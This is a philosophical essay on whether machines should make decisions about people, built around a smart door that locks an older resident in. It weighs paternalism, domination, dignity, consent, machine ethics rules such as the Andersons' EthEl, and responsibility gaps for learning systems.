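For the resident, having the last word would mean a handle that opens the door from the inside regardless of the software's decision. It would not help with the unanswered call, because a person who calls for help needs somebody to act, and overruling a machine only stops it from acting. Giving the user the last word is also inappropriate where a device protects other people. Few of us would let a drunk driver overrule a lock on his ignition. Workplaces fall somewhere in between, because an employer has its own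 reasons to override a worker who takes risks. Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, explored paternalism in British road maintenance and construction.

In care for older people, an override that seems reasonable can lead to more restrictive ones. Sharkey and Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* begins with a robot that warns someone that she has left the cooker on. The robot could go further and turn the cooker off, or gently restrain her from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. Each step prevents an accident, but Sharkey and Sharkey fear a slope towards "authoritarian robotics", with the extreme case being a robot that takes high-calorie food away from a woman to keep her from becoming obese. They also fear it could amount to "imprisonment in the home without trial" if sensors locked the door when she tried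 to leave her room, or if robots followed her outside and guided her home.

Prescott (2013), in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes*, replies that such arguments need a more thorough analysis of how likely the worst outcome is. He is right that a designer who has a robot turn off cookers need not have it take away cake. Still, there is some reason to expect the restrictions to spread. A human carer who wants to hold an old woman back has to do it by hand each time, while she protests, and cannot keep it up all day. Once a provider has installed the sensors and the lock, it can restrict another activity by changing the software and give the same justification as before.

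Sharkey and Sharkey also describe a smart home that stopped well short of this. Orpwood and colleagues developed it for one man with dementia, after recording his behaviour in detail and consulting his daughter and care workers. The system turned off the cooker or the taps if he left them on for some time, but he could override it. If he went near his apartment door at night, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. His sleep and continence improved. One man's results are weak evidence about other residents, and a recording of a daughter's voice is a strong form of steering. But the designers dealt with a real danger and still left him able to go out.

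### The power to lock the door

Unlike these complaints, which are about what machines do, the domination argument is about what somebody could do with them. Republican philosophers illustrate it with a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave lives as he pleases, but only for as long as the master allows it, so he is not free. The company that runs the front door has the same kind of power over the resident. Unless she has some effective control over how the company uses that power, she is unfree even when the door opens.

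This argument does not depend on how likely the company is to lock the resident in. The company could do so by changing a setting, whereas a neighbour who used a chain and padlock would be committing a crime, and he knows that she could call the police. The argument can seem exaggerated if one overlooks this difference. Her freedom depends on whether she can check the company's power, so a law, a clause in her tenancy agreement or a handle on the inside could each make her freer without changing anything about an ordinary night.

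Domination can also change how a resident lives. If she knows that the system looks for signs of confusion, she may walk briskly past the sensors and decide not to turn back for her umbrella. Nobody has interfered with her, and according to the log, the door opened every time.

The argument as it stands requires a master, someone who can impose their will on others. It works against the company, but it is less clear whether it applies to a system that nobody controls, because software has no will of its own.

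### Better government, less freedom

In *Why not Rule by Algorithms?*, his contribution to Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Zsolt Kapelner imagines that algorithms have taken over all political decisions. They work without human supervision, and their makers cannot precisely control or predict the results, so nobody rules through them. The algorithms do not form a single mind with wishes of its own, and they govern far better than people do.

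Kapelner argues that this would be a good reason to replace democracy if only outcomes mattered. He considers David Estlund's objection to government by experts. Estlund holds that power over others is legitimate only if its holders can justify it to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and that people can reasonably suspect experts of hidden biases. They can suspect algorithms of the same, especially if nobody can follow the reasoning. Kapelner replies that we demand this kind of justification because some people are ruling others, which threatens their standing as equals. When algorithms rule, no person rules another, so a suspicion of bias is not enough reason to reject them.

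Kapelner's own objection is about freedom. He borrows a case from Gwilym Blunt, in which a legislator sets up an unjust apartheid system, leaves its enforcement to automatons that nobody can reprogram, and then dies. No master remains, yet the people under the system still seem unfree. Kapelner then imagines that a scientist, whom he may never meet again, implants a chip in his brain. Whenever he faces a career decision, the chip stops him from deliberating and picks an option at random. He has lost freedom because his own will no longer affects these decisions, even though nobody else's will has replaced it. Kapelner grants that "domination" may be the wrong word for this, but he thinks the loss of freedom is real.

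People often remain free even when their wishes have no effect. For example, nobody can breathe unaided in outer space, however much they want to. Kapelner argues that rule by algorithm is different because it is a human arrangement that citizens created and could change. Citizens have no say in the rules it imposes on them, and he concludes that greater efficiency cannot make up for that.

The chip is an imperfect comparison because it chooses at random, whereas good algorithms would take account of what people want. A door system could ask the resident why she is going out and give weight to her answer. But it could treat her wish as evidence of what would be good for her rather than as a decision, and might still keep the door shut after considering everything she tells it. She would then not have the final say, even on a question as personal as whether to go for a walk.

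Kapelner's conclusion is about all the decisions of a political community, and it would be too strong for most buildings. People often give up small freedoms, for instance by moving into a block with noise rules. Access through the front door is a larger matter, because a resident who cannot climb out of a window depends on that door to reach everything outside.

### Signs, speed bumps and bolts

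Housing blocks have always had rules, so why should a lock be worse than a notice telling residents not to go out after eleven? In an interview with Braun (2016), *Resistance is futile!*, the philosopher Bibi van den Berg compares two ways of slowing down traffic. Drivers who see a speed-limit sign slow down of their own accord, but with a speed bump, she says, "disobedience becomes impossible". Disobedience is impossible with a bolted door, though a driver in a hurry can still speed over a bump if she accepts the damage to her car.

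A resident who hears somebody shouting for help in the street can break the rule on the notice and run outside. She can also argue about what the rule means, because whoever wrote it may not have been thinking of the garden. Afterwards she can offer an excuse, and the manager can accept it. In each case she acts first and answers for it later. A bolt stops her from leaving unless a designer foresaw her situation and made an exception for it. The car that keeps its door shut in a no-parking zone has the same fault if the driver stopped because her passenger had collapsed.

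Broken rules also provide information. If half the residents ignore the notice to stay in, the manager learns that something is wrong with the rule or with his explanation of it. A bolt on the door would keep them all in without showing him whether they accept the rule.

Two legal scholars base a moral argument on this difference. Roger Brownsword argues that when regulators replace "you ought not" with "you cannot", people lose the chance to do the right thing because it is right. Ian Kerr, writing about digital locks, called this the automation of virtue and feared that it would hinder the moral development of the people the locks restrain. Susienka had a similar fear about judges and doctors who hand over their decisions.

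The moral argument has limits. Nobody wants murder to stay easy so that people can take credit for refraining, and a barrier at a level crossing saves lives without removing any choice worth having. A bolt also avoids the penalties that a rule usually needs. Barriers do the most damage where people often have good reasons for an exception and a designer cannot predict those reasons. An older woman probably has such reasons for going out at night.

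### Keeping people in control of smart cities

Norbert Streitz wants people to "own the loop" and not merely be in it. He presents his proposals and applies them to cities in *Grand challenges for ambient intelligence and implications for design contexts* (Streitz, Charitos and colleagues, 2019). He groups the problems of automation into three sets. Systems make errors, such as when a car misreads a speed-limit sign. They are rigid, such as when an automated call centre can't handle a slightly unusual request. And people often cannot trace how a system reached its result. Streitz thinks progress may partly remedy the errors and the rigidity, but he expects the untraceable decisions to remain.

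Streitz's design goal is that "smart spaces make people smarter". A system built this way informs people and leaves the decision to them. The housing block's door could warn the resident that it is freezing outside and that the last bus has gone, and then open. Streitz accepts that nobody can process all the data or make every decision, so users should be able to set how much the system does for them. Designers have to plan for this from the start, because users can only adjust what the system lets them adjust. He also wants people to control which data a system gets, for what purpose and for how long, with privacy as the default.

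Streitz admits that all this is harder in public. Several systems with different permissions may overlap in one street, and people cannot opt out of data collection they do not know about. Individual settings also help little where people have to share the result, since two pedestrians cannot set the same street lamp to different levels of brightness.

Helbing and colleagues would deal with this by involving citizens in the design and having the city, rather than a company, decide on its goals. They also argue against central control on technical grounds. Traffic lights that respond to short-term predictions of local queues can outperform lights run from a control centre. This weakens the claim that a city must manage everything from one place to work well, although local control gives a pedestrian no more say over when the lights change.

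A shared front door allows a simpler solution. The residents could decide together on the rules for letting strangers in, while each of them could still open the door from the inside, as with an emergency exit.

### Consent and older walls

Many people want these systems and agree to them. If the resident signed a contract that mentioned the night lock, she seems to have used her freedom rather than lost it, and banning such contracts would itself be paternalistic.

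Langheinrich, whom Brey quotes, answers that consent comes "dangerously close to blackmailing" when the only alternative is to do without. In theory, someone who has to accept surveillance to enter a public building can walk away, and so can an older woman whose only alternative to the lock is a secure ward. Brey adds that people often consent with little idea of what information a system collects or how others could use it. Users also cannot approve every step an ambient system takes, so designers build the permissions in and users have to trust the settings. Many of the people affected, such as the resident's visitors or pedestrians who meet a delivery robot on the pavement, have not agreed to anything.

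Berzuk and colleagues doubt that information would solve the problem. Even infants treat faces and lifelike movement as signs of a social being, and adults grow attached to film characters they know are fictional. A user could therefore understand how a social robot works and still respond to it as if it cared about her. Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments on robot persuasion use staged scenarios that exaggerate the effect. Their argument also applies better to a care robot that talks the resident out of her walk than to a lock, which does not need to persuade her.

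Consent can still matter. A resident in the early stages of dementia might ask the staff to lock the door at night because she is afraid of wandering into the road. She is governing her own life when she asks for this, and a ban on such arrangements would take that choice from her. But if she wants to go out at 2 a.m., she may be withdrawing her consent, or this may be the very situation she wanted the lock for. Opponents of domination would insist that she at least be able to cancel the arrangement when she is clear-headed, because people who consent to a power they can never revoke are still dominated by it.

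Another objection is that locks and walls have always limited people's movements, yet hardly anybody thinks a garden wall violates their freedom. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further and argues that because technology always helps shape what people do, freedom lies in how they relate to its influence.

A wall is visible, blocks everyone alike, and takes a builder to move, so people can plan their lives around it. The door system applies different rules to different residents, and the company can change those rules overnight without anyone in the building noticing. But some older locks were no better, since a nurse with the key to a secure ward has the same power over the patients as the company has over the residents. People who hold the freedom view can accept this, because they would make the same complaint about the ward, but they have to give up the claim that smart locks create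 a new kind of wrong. Software makes an old wrong cheaper and brings it to buildings whose owners would never have paid somebody to guard the door.

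## The view that good machine decisions can respect people and widen their freedom

Cheap software can also benefit residents. Suppose the housing block used to have a bolted door, and anyone who wanted to go out after eleven had to wake the night porter. He worried about accidents, so he talked many residents out of going, and he opened the door faster for the ones he liked. A good door system would let out any resident who could look after herself, at any hour, without making her explain herself. People who defend machine decisions think she is better off with the system. They care about how she fares and whether the rules are fair, and they care who or what applies the rules only if that affects her treatment.

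They can still condemn the system that locked her in at 2 a.m., since it was wrong about her and left her call unanswered. But they would replace it with a better system, and would want the porter back only if he did the job better.

### Handing over the small choices

In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) argues that a person does not always lose control when a machine takes over a decision, though people often assume so. He imagines Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. With a robot, she can ask for the tea and go on reading. The robot decides many details on the way, such as how to avoid the cat's tail. If the robot were remote-controlled, Sally could decide these details herself, but she would have to put down her novel to steer it and would have less control over how she spent her afternoon.

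Sally asked for the tea, but in Formosa's other example the robot acts unprompted. It picks a shirt and tie for Sam, a businessman, and orders his taxi while he reads the documents for his meeting. Formosa thinks Sam gains personal autonomy too, because he cares more about the reading than about choosing a tie.

It also matters whose decision the machine takes over. Formosa mentions Corti, a program that analyses the breathing and speech of people who phone the emergency services and warns the operator of a possible heart attack. If Corti sent ambulances by itself, the operator would no longer decide when to send one. The caller never made that decision, so she would lose no control over her own life, and she would benefit if the ambulance came sooner.

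Formosa hopes that robots could also strengthen people's ability to govern themselves, for instance by encouraging them until they trust their own judgement. The evidence for this is thin. He cites a review of social robots for older adults that found few high-quality studies, though some suggested less agitation, anxiety and loneliness. He also makes a riskier proposal, that a robot could read a person's emotions from her face, her speech and the carbon dioxide in her breath, and delay carrying out a serious command until she has calmed down. Formosa counts this as helping her make choices that are really her own. But if she asked the robot to unlock the front door, it would keep her inside until she calmed down, even if she had every reason to be upset.

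He also describes how robots can reduce autonomy by manipulating their users, letting their skills decline, or malfunctioning after a software update. Someone who relies on a robot for most of what she does depends on a company that wants to make money, and people who cannot afford a robot miss the benefits. Most importantly, he concedes that if a robot makes large decisions for someone, such as whom she dates or which school her child attends, she loses autonomy even if she signed up for the service and the robot chooses well.

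This concession rules out the simplest version of the view, on which only good results matter. Well-being must include having a say in the important parts of one's life. Sally can let software choose the robot's route across the carpet, but the decision about whether she may leave the building is too important to hand over in the same way.

### Help that does not come from a person

Some frail people would rather use a machine than ask somebody for help. *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen, 2019) draws on Pirhonen's interviews with people in long-term care, who told him how a walker let them go to the bathroom without the nursing staff. Older people try hard to avoid feeling like a burden, and a robot does not get annoyed however often they ask for help. The paper also cites literature in which care robots protect people's privacy in the toilet and shower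 better than human nurses do, and the lack of a human is the main appeal for someone who dreads being undressed by a stranger.

A walker makes no decisions, however, so the interviews show only that people value aids they control. The same people also willingly handed many tasks to others. One woman who could not move around had a visiting friend arrange her closets to her instructions, and one man left his medication entirely to his doctor. Laitinen and colleagues borrow a distinction from George Agich that fits these cases. An autonomous person makes her own decisions but may need help carrying them out, while an independent person both makes them and carries them out herself. A robot that fetches and lifts on request can give a frail woman more independence and more autonomy. If the robot decides when she may get up, she may be better off with a friend's help.

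She may also prefer the robot because her culture treats dependence as failure. Laitinen and colleagues think shame about needing help is hard to defend, since everybody depends on others at some stage of life. But she needs the bathroom now and cannot wait for her culture to change, and her wish for privacy would make sense in any culture.

Laitinen and colleagues base their account of dignity on a status that everyone has and nobody can lose. It requires others to treat a person as someone with needs, as an agent, and as a thinking, feeling subject. Some of these demands are negative, such as not harming her or blocking what she is trying to do, and others are positive, such as meeting her needs and helping her act. They call a breach of a negative demand a violation and a breach of a positive one neglect. Locking the resident in would be a violation if she did not deserve it, and ignoring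 her call for help would be neglect.

Laitinen and colleagues use a comparison with a clock to explain how these demands can apply to a robot that has no moral agency and therefore no duties. A clock has no duty to be punctual, but it ought to keep good time, and this gives clockmakers and sellers duties. Similarly, a care robot ought to help people without harming them or getting in their way. This gives defenders of machine decisions a standard of respectful treatment that a machine can meet without having a mind.

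Critics of care robots often cite a scene that Amanda Sharkey imagined, in which an old woman has had no human visitors for days and strokes a robot seal while another robot brings her food. Laitinen and colleagues reply that real life may already be worse, with the woman alone in her room without a robot seal, and a hurried nurse dropping off her food. That is a fair reply to anyone who compares robots with ideal nurses, but a poor argument for buying robots if the same money would pay for more nurses.

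Laitinen and colleagues argue that a robot can take care of someone, by bathing her or giving her medicine, but cannot care about her. They conclude that robotic care on its own "amounts to neglect", although this matters less if she has plenty of company elsewhere. They want robots to work alongside nurses, so that the nurses have more time for people, and they want older people to have a say in whether their care home uses robots.

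### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Huq argues against a right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its advocates. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines the main reasons for such a right and finds that none of them supports it in general. He prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) also describes him as wanting better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

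Huq focuses on the state, particularly on decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. He argues that in these decisions machines often wrongly flag fewer people and also wrongly clear fewer. One study he cites found that moving from judges to machine-led decisions could cut the share of repeat offenders among released domestic-violence defendants from 20% to 10%. He notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict an individual's violence. Mistakes may also fall more heavily on one race than another, and the usual measures of false positives cannot mathematically all be equalised at once. Huq takes this problem seriously, but he points out that going back to human judges would leave it in place and produce more mistakes overall.

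He thinks the argument from dignity assumes that people feel more respected when a human decides. A defendant or welfare applicant may stand before a powerful stranger who airs her faults in public, ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her. A machine would spare her this. She may not understand a human court either, since criminal procedure baffles most defendants about as much as an algorithm would.

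Huq presents this as plausible and does not measure how people feel. The idea is also incomplete, because a rude official wrongs an applicant by not giving her the attention she is owed, and replacing him with a machine removes the rudeness without providing that attention. Still, many people would accept that exchange, and it is hard to tell them they are mistaken about their own dignity.

Huq answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, so a hope for it cannot support a right. That is true of a prison sentence, but when the porter lets the resident sit in the garden for ten minutes, he may only be giving her something she already had a right to.

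The hardest case for Huq comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused housing assistance until "one conscientious human being" looked into it. The case suggests that people need someone they can give information that the software lacks. Huq takes this argument more seriously than the claim that participation matters for its own sake, but he doubts that individual appeals always help. In a shorter essay for Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's grades. If the low grades were right and the human reviewers raise them anyway, the appeals add errors. He would rather have reviewers examine how the whole tool performs.

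If a call system is well calibrated, about five of every 100 calls it rates as 5% likely to be emergencies will turn out to be emergencies. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality, but good calibration alone would not protect the resident. A perfectly calibrated system that ignores every call rated below 10% would ignore those five emergencies, even though each caller would have had the well-calibrated system she was entitled to.

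*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging such a rule by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its predictions about her are, and how much harm a mistake would do. When someone calls for help, the potential harm is so large that even a 5% chance of that harm is a good reason to answer.

Huq would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision requires a moral judgement. Whether a confused resident may risk her own safety is partly a moral question, so his article gives little support for locking the door. It does suggest that she should not assume a human would treat her better.

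### A formula for dignity

Some researchers have tried to build respect into the software. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, propose a "computational model of dignity" for robots that help older adults. So far they have modelled only one part of dignity, the person's autonomy. Their idea comes from occupational therapy, where therapists try to give enough help to keep a person from losing confidence and giving up, but not so much that she becomes dependent.

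The robot uses a person's progress, how long she has been stuck, and signals such as a confused look to estimate how much help she needs. It then chooses an action from a nine-level scale that therapists use, which runs from a few encouraging words to doing the whole task. In Wilson and Tickle-Degnen's example, a person sorting pills into a grid puts one in the wrong place. A first mistake suggests a need of 2, so the robot gives level 2 help by saying that she may have made a mistake. If she hesitates and looks at the robot, it raises the estimate to 3 and suggests where to put the blue pill.

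They score the effect on her autonomy as follows, where *c* is the largest possible gap between need and help:

autonomy = (*c* − |need − assistance|) / *c*

If need and help both run from 1 to 9, *c* is 8. A person with a need of 3 who gets level 3 help scores 1. If the robot gives her level 2 help, she scores 7/8, or about 0.88. If it sorts the pills itself, which is level 9 help, she scores 2/8, or 0.25.

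Their printed formula for choosing an action omits the vertical bars that make any gap count as positive. Without them, the robot should pick the action with the smallest value of need minus assistance, which for a need of 3 is level 9 (3 − 9 = −6). A programmer who copied the formula exactly would build a robot that takes over every task. Their explanation shows they mean the closest match, so the omission is probably a mistake.

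A bigger limitation is that the score measures only how well the help fits the need, not whether the person wants to sort her pills. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen write that people in therapy should be free to use their own judgement about a care plan, but someone could score a perfect 1 while doing a task she would rather refuse.

### A reminder that weighs a refusal

Refusal is the central problem in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, by the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson. They follow W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty takes priority, but the Andersons wanted a rule that a computer could apply.

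They started with a doctor whose competent adult patient refuses a treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm (nonmaleficence) and promote the patient's welfare (beneficence). Each option scores −2 on a duty it strongly violates, −1 on one it violates less strongly, 0 on one that is not involved, +1 on one it satisfies to some extent and +2 on one it satisfies strongly.

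In their example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. He understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are unlikely to be severe.

| | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up the rows would favour trying again, 1 to 0. But according to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept the refusal, so simple addition gives the wrong answer.

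They let a computer find a better rule. Their scheme allows 18 combinations of scores. The computer derived a rule from the ethicists' answers for four of them, and the rule gave the right answers for the other 14. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to promote welfare. The antibiotic refusal is fully autonomous, so the doctor accepts it. If panic had kept the patient from thinking clearly, accepting would score only +1 for autonomy, and even the mild harm would be enough reason to challenge the refusal.

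The Andersons used the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medication and decides whether a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor. Contacting the supervisor replaces the doctor's second attempt. UConn Today describes a version in a toddler-sized Nao robot, which also uses the rule to decide how often to remind people.

The substitution is not quite fair to the patient, because a robot that contacts a supervisor reports her to someone else, whereas a doctor who asks again keeps the matter between the two of them. She loses some privacy, which none of the three duties covers directly, and a mistaken report is an action she doesn't deserve. The rule also requires the robot to know whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is hard even for a doctor.

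Even so, the rule would have served the resident better than the door system did. It allows a machine only to accept a person's decision or to question it. On the Andersons' scale, making a person do what she does not want to do is a strong violation of autonomy, worth −2. A door that followed the rule could ask the resident whether she was sure, or call a member of staff to talk to her, but it would not be allowed to keep her in.

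The Andersons add that machines should act only where ethicists agree on the right behaviour. This would exclude many decisions about confused people at doors. They also argue in Scientific American that a robot with explicit principles could cite them when somebody asks it to justify itself, which a porter acting on a hunch could not do.

### Confinement for other people's benefit

If what matters is how people fare, it seems that enough benefit to others could justify locking somebody in. Suppose forty neighbours would each sleep slightly better if one resident's front door stayed locked all night. If each neighbour gains 1 point and the resident loses 2, locking the door produces a net gain of 38 points. Nobody has misjudged her, and everyone's interests count equally.

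Some proposals for machine ethics come close to this kind of sum. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties* argues that a well-programmed artificial agent may have a single duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", which means bringing about enough expected welfare, not necessarily the most possible. The proposal is about caring for patients, but if a designer counted the welfare of everyone in the building, such an agent could approve the lock.

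Most defenders of machine decisions can reject the sum, because they also require a fair procedure. Each of the forty neighbours loses a little sleep, while the resident loses her freedom to leave her own home. None of them has a complaint as serious as hers, and adding up their small complaints does not give anyone a large one. Anderson and Anderson likewise reject theories that can sacrifice one person for the greater good. If ethicists recommend different actions in two cases with identical scores, the Andersons take this as a sign that their scheme needs another duty or a finer scale. A duty not to confine people for others' convenience could be added to the software this way.

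But benefits to others must matter, since few people object to isolating someone with a deadly infection. Each person she might infect could die, which is at least as serious a complaint as hers, and milder measures may not be enough. The lives saved justify confining her, but her loss still counts, so she can demand an explanation, decent conditions and release as soon as the danger has passed. In a system that only compared total benefits and harms, there would be no reason to grant her any of these once the total favoured confining her.

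The view passes this test only if it includes limits on what may be done to one person for the sake of others. Those limits bring it closer to the view that the wrong is a loss of freedom. The remaining difference is that its defenders would trust a machine to keep within the limits.

### Following a rule and respecting a person

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because it is good for business, and so does what duty requires, but not out of duty. The reminder robot is even further from respect in this sense, because it has no motives. If respect is an attitude, no rule can give it to a machine, and Susienka would say that the patient has still not received what she has a claim to.

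But the customer gets the right change either way. Zając argued that an enemy soldier has a right to be treated in a certain way but not to be thought of in a certain way, and Laitinen and colleagues apply a similar argument to care. They require a robot to work in certain ways, which it can do without thinking.

The antibiotic case supports this view better than the shopkeeper case. A nurse might find the patient's religion silly and press him harder because of it. Under the Andersons' rule, the robot gives his refusal full weight as long as he understands it and makes it freely, whatever anyone thinks of his beliefs. Recognition respect should work this way because it does not depend on a person's merits. The robot does not feel respect, but its behaviour follows this pattern more reliably than the nurse's.

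The same feature makes the rule less useful when someone has a reason its writers did not foresee. A patient may refuse a pill tonight because it makes her drowsy and her sister is about to phone. A good nurse would suggest taking it after the call. A robot following the rule can only accept the refusal or send for a supervisor, unless somebody has added another option. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally to the argument that machines must be an improvement because human decisions are so flawed. They think this argument overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

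Defenders can answer that they don't want machines to make every decision about people. Huq leaves out moral judgements, and the Andersons leave out cases on which ethicists disagree. Within those limits, a machine could spare many people a bad-tempered or prejudiced official. This answer is convincing for reminders, tea and routine access to a building, but less convincing when the person needs the interaction itself. Formosa suggests that a robot that appears to take someone's wishes seriously might strengthen her self-respect, but he also warns that it may disrespect her by giving her false beliefs about its inner life. If she is lonely and presses the call button mainly to hear a voice, a polite machine can answer promptly without giving her the company she wanted.

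## The view that people behind the machine decide

On the fourth view, the people who designed, sold, bought and configured the door system decided what would happen to someone like the resident, and the lock carried out their choices. The system itself decided nothing, so it is a mistake to ask whether it should have decided about her. Some who hold this view add that she was never free of technology. Long before anyone installed sensors, the weight of the front door and the lack of a street lamp influenced whether she went out at night.

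### Freedom as a relation to technology

Verbeek (2009), in *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, argues that people and technology produce actions together, so it is a mistake to picture a free person using a neutral tool. Suppose a sensor in a nursing home indicates that somebody may have fallen out of bed. The nurse still decides whether to look in, but without the sensor she would not have faced that choice. Verbeek even attributes intentions to devices, in the sense of the Latin *intendere*, "to give direction", though he does not mean that a sensor wants anything. The sensor's influence depends on what its designers intended and on how the nurses fit it into their work.

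Verbeek draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault for his idea that freedom lies in how people relate to such influences. A person develops this relation to a device by noticing how it affects her, deciding how to live with it and helping to shape what it does. Verbeek takes seriously the danger Brey describes, that people may lose control to their surroundings, but he thinks trying to keep technology out is futile.

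Verbeek supports this with a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg, where a system in people's cars kept them to the local speed limit. Most drivers came to enjoy a calmer style of driving. He thinks they gave up some supposed autonomy and gained a form of freedom. But people also get used to restrictions that do them no good, so the drivers' contentment is weak evidence that they were free. It also matters that the system limited only their speed and let them choose where to go, whereas the locked door keeps the resident from going anywhere.

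A prisoner who reflects on his cell and builds a life around it is still locked up, and Verbeek's definition does not explain what he lacks. Verbeek says that the speed limiter considerably restricted the drivers' freedom, so he relies on the ordinary idea of freedom as well as his own. His account works better as an addition to that idea. A resident needs an open door, and also needs to understand and have some say over the influences that remain once it is open.

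### What Verbeek would ask of the locked door

Verbeek distinguishes technologies that coerce people, persuade them, or seduce them by making one option more attractive. The bolt coerces the resident. A recorded voice telling her to go back to bed would try to persuade her, and a warm lounge next to a dark entrance hall might seduce her into staying. In each case, Verbeek would ask whether she knows how the building is influencing her and what she can do about it. For example, she cannot object to the software treating hesitation as a sign of confusion if she thinks the lock has jammed. Understanding this is a lot to ask of someone with dementia, and Verbeek does not explain how she could develop a relation to a system she cannot understand.

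Verbeek would also ask what idea of a good life the designers built into the door. By fitting a lock that keeps older people in at night, they put a longer, safer life ahead of a riskier one that includes walks in the garden. Verbeek remarks that a law forcing people to exercise and drink less would cause great consternation, yet a device can promote the same ideal without any public debate. He wants democratic procedures for shaping such devices because he does not think designers should have to decide alone how far a device may influence people.

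Designers still have to anticipate side effects, which are hard to predict. According to Verbeek, energy-saving light bulbs increased electricity use because people left them on in sheds and gardens. He warns that a fall alarm may lead carers to pay less attention to the people it protects. A call button poses a similar danger because staff who trust it have less reason to walk down the corridor and look in.

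Verbeek distinguishes causing something from being morally answerable for it. People are usually answerable only for what they do freely and knowingly, and technology affects both conditions. A device cannot answer for anything, but Verbeek thinks people are not the ultimate cause of what they do with devices. He therefore divides responsibility between users and designers. This works for his example of a driver whose dashboard suggests changing gear, but less well for his example of a surveillance camera that wrongly identifies someone as suspicious. He says such errors seem to happen more often to people of colour and elderly people, because of how the software handles contrasts of light on skin. The person in front of the camera neither uses it nor designed it, and Verbeek says little about the authority that installed it.

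### The people who profit and the people who pay

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) are mainly concerned with such authorities and companies. They agree that technology is part of human life, as a blind person's cane extends her body, but deny that people and things are equal partners. The cane belongs to somebody's life and has no life of its own. They think a robot is likewise not the kind of thing that could have rights or take blame.

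Birhane and van Dijk argue against philosophers who would give robots rights. They warn that making machines responsible would relieve the people who are actually responsible of their duties. The argument also applies to talk of robots that decide. If we say the door decided to keep the resident in, we start discussing how intelligent the door is and forget the provider that wanted to save a porter's wages.

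They also think that "autonomous" systems depend on much hidden human work. Poorly paid workers label images to train software to recognise them, and people do some of this work unpaid when they solve a puzzle to get into a website. If the door system learned from video, its criteria for confusion may come partly from a stranger who spent three seconds labelling a clip of an old woman in a hallway. Birhane and van Dijk quote Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more advanced a system is, the more crucial the human contribution becomes.

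The harm falls mostly on people who are already disadvantaged, such as a wheelchair user who couldn't reach the pavement because a delivery robot was in the way. Birhane and van Dijk think that asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights is like protecting the gun instead of the victim. They would rather ask why a company is allowed to take over public space for profit.

RTÉ's *How to ensure robots behave nicely in the city* applies the same view to whole cities, where corporations shape the algorithms and governments decide how to use them. One of its examples is the film *Minority Report*, in which a murder-prediction system rigged by a senior officer accuses an innocent policeman. Yet the article ends by calling for robots to be accountable for their actions, language that Birhane and van Dijk object to.

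Birhane and van Dijk hold companies, engineers, policymakers and the public responsible for protecting people's rights. With so many parties responsible, each can blame the others. Birhane and van Dijk admit that accountability often cannot be traced to individuals, but argue that this is no reason to make machines responsible. They are right about that, but it does not follow that some person is always responsible.

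### The responsibility gap

The film has a culprit, but Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns, there may be no one to hold responsible. His principle is that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. This principle works well for ordinary products. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

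Matthias then considers the lifts in a tall office building, which learn by trial and error where people are likely to be waiting. If the 34th floor hosts a week-long conference, for example, idle lifts should wait there that week but not afterwards. He imagines that one of these lifts strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer wrote the learning program, but the lift has since changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. According to Matthias, the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay, so it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

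A system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, so better programming would not remove the problem. Even if the lifts were mathematically proven to eventually achieve the shortest average wait, a particular passenger could still wait a long time on a given afternoon. A person also cannot supervise sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building from moment to moment. Matthias calls it a "responsibility gap" when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to be held responsible for it.

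The claim that people decide everything the door system does faces a serious objection if the system learns. Somebody set the original threshold for dismissing calls, but the system may have raised it since, perhaps because staff marked many calls from one corridor as false alarms. By the night the resident presses the button, the system may be using a threshold that nobody chose or even knows.

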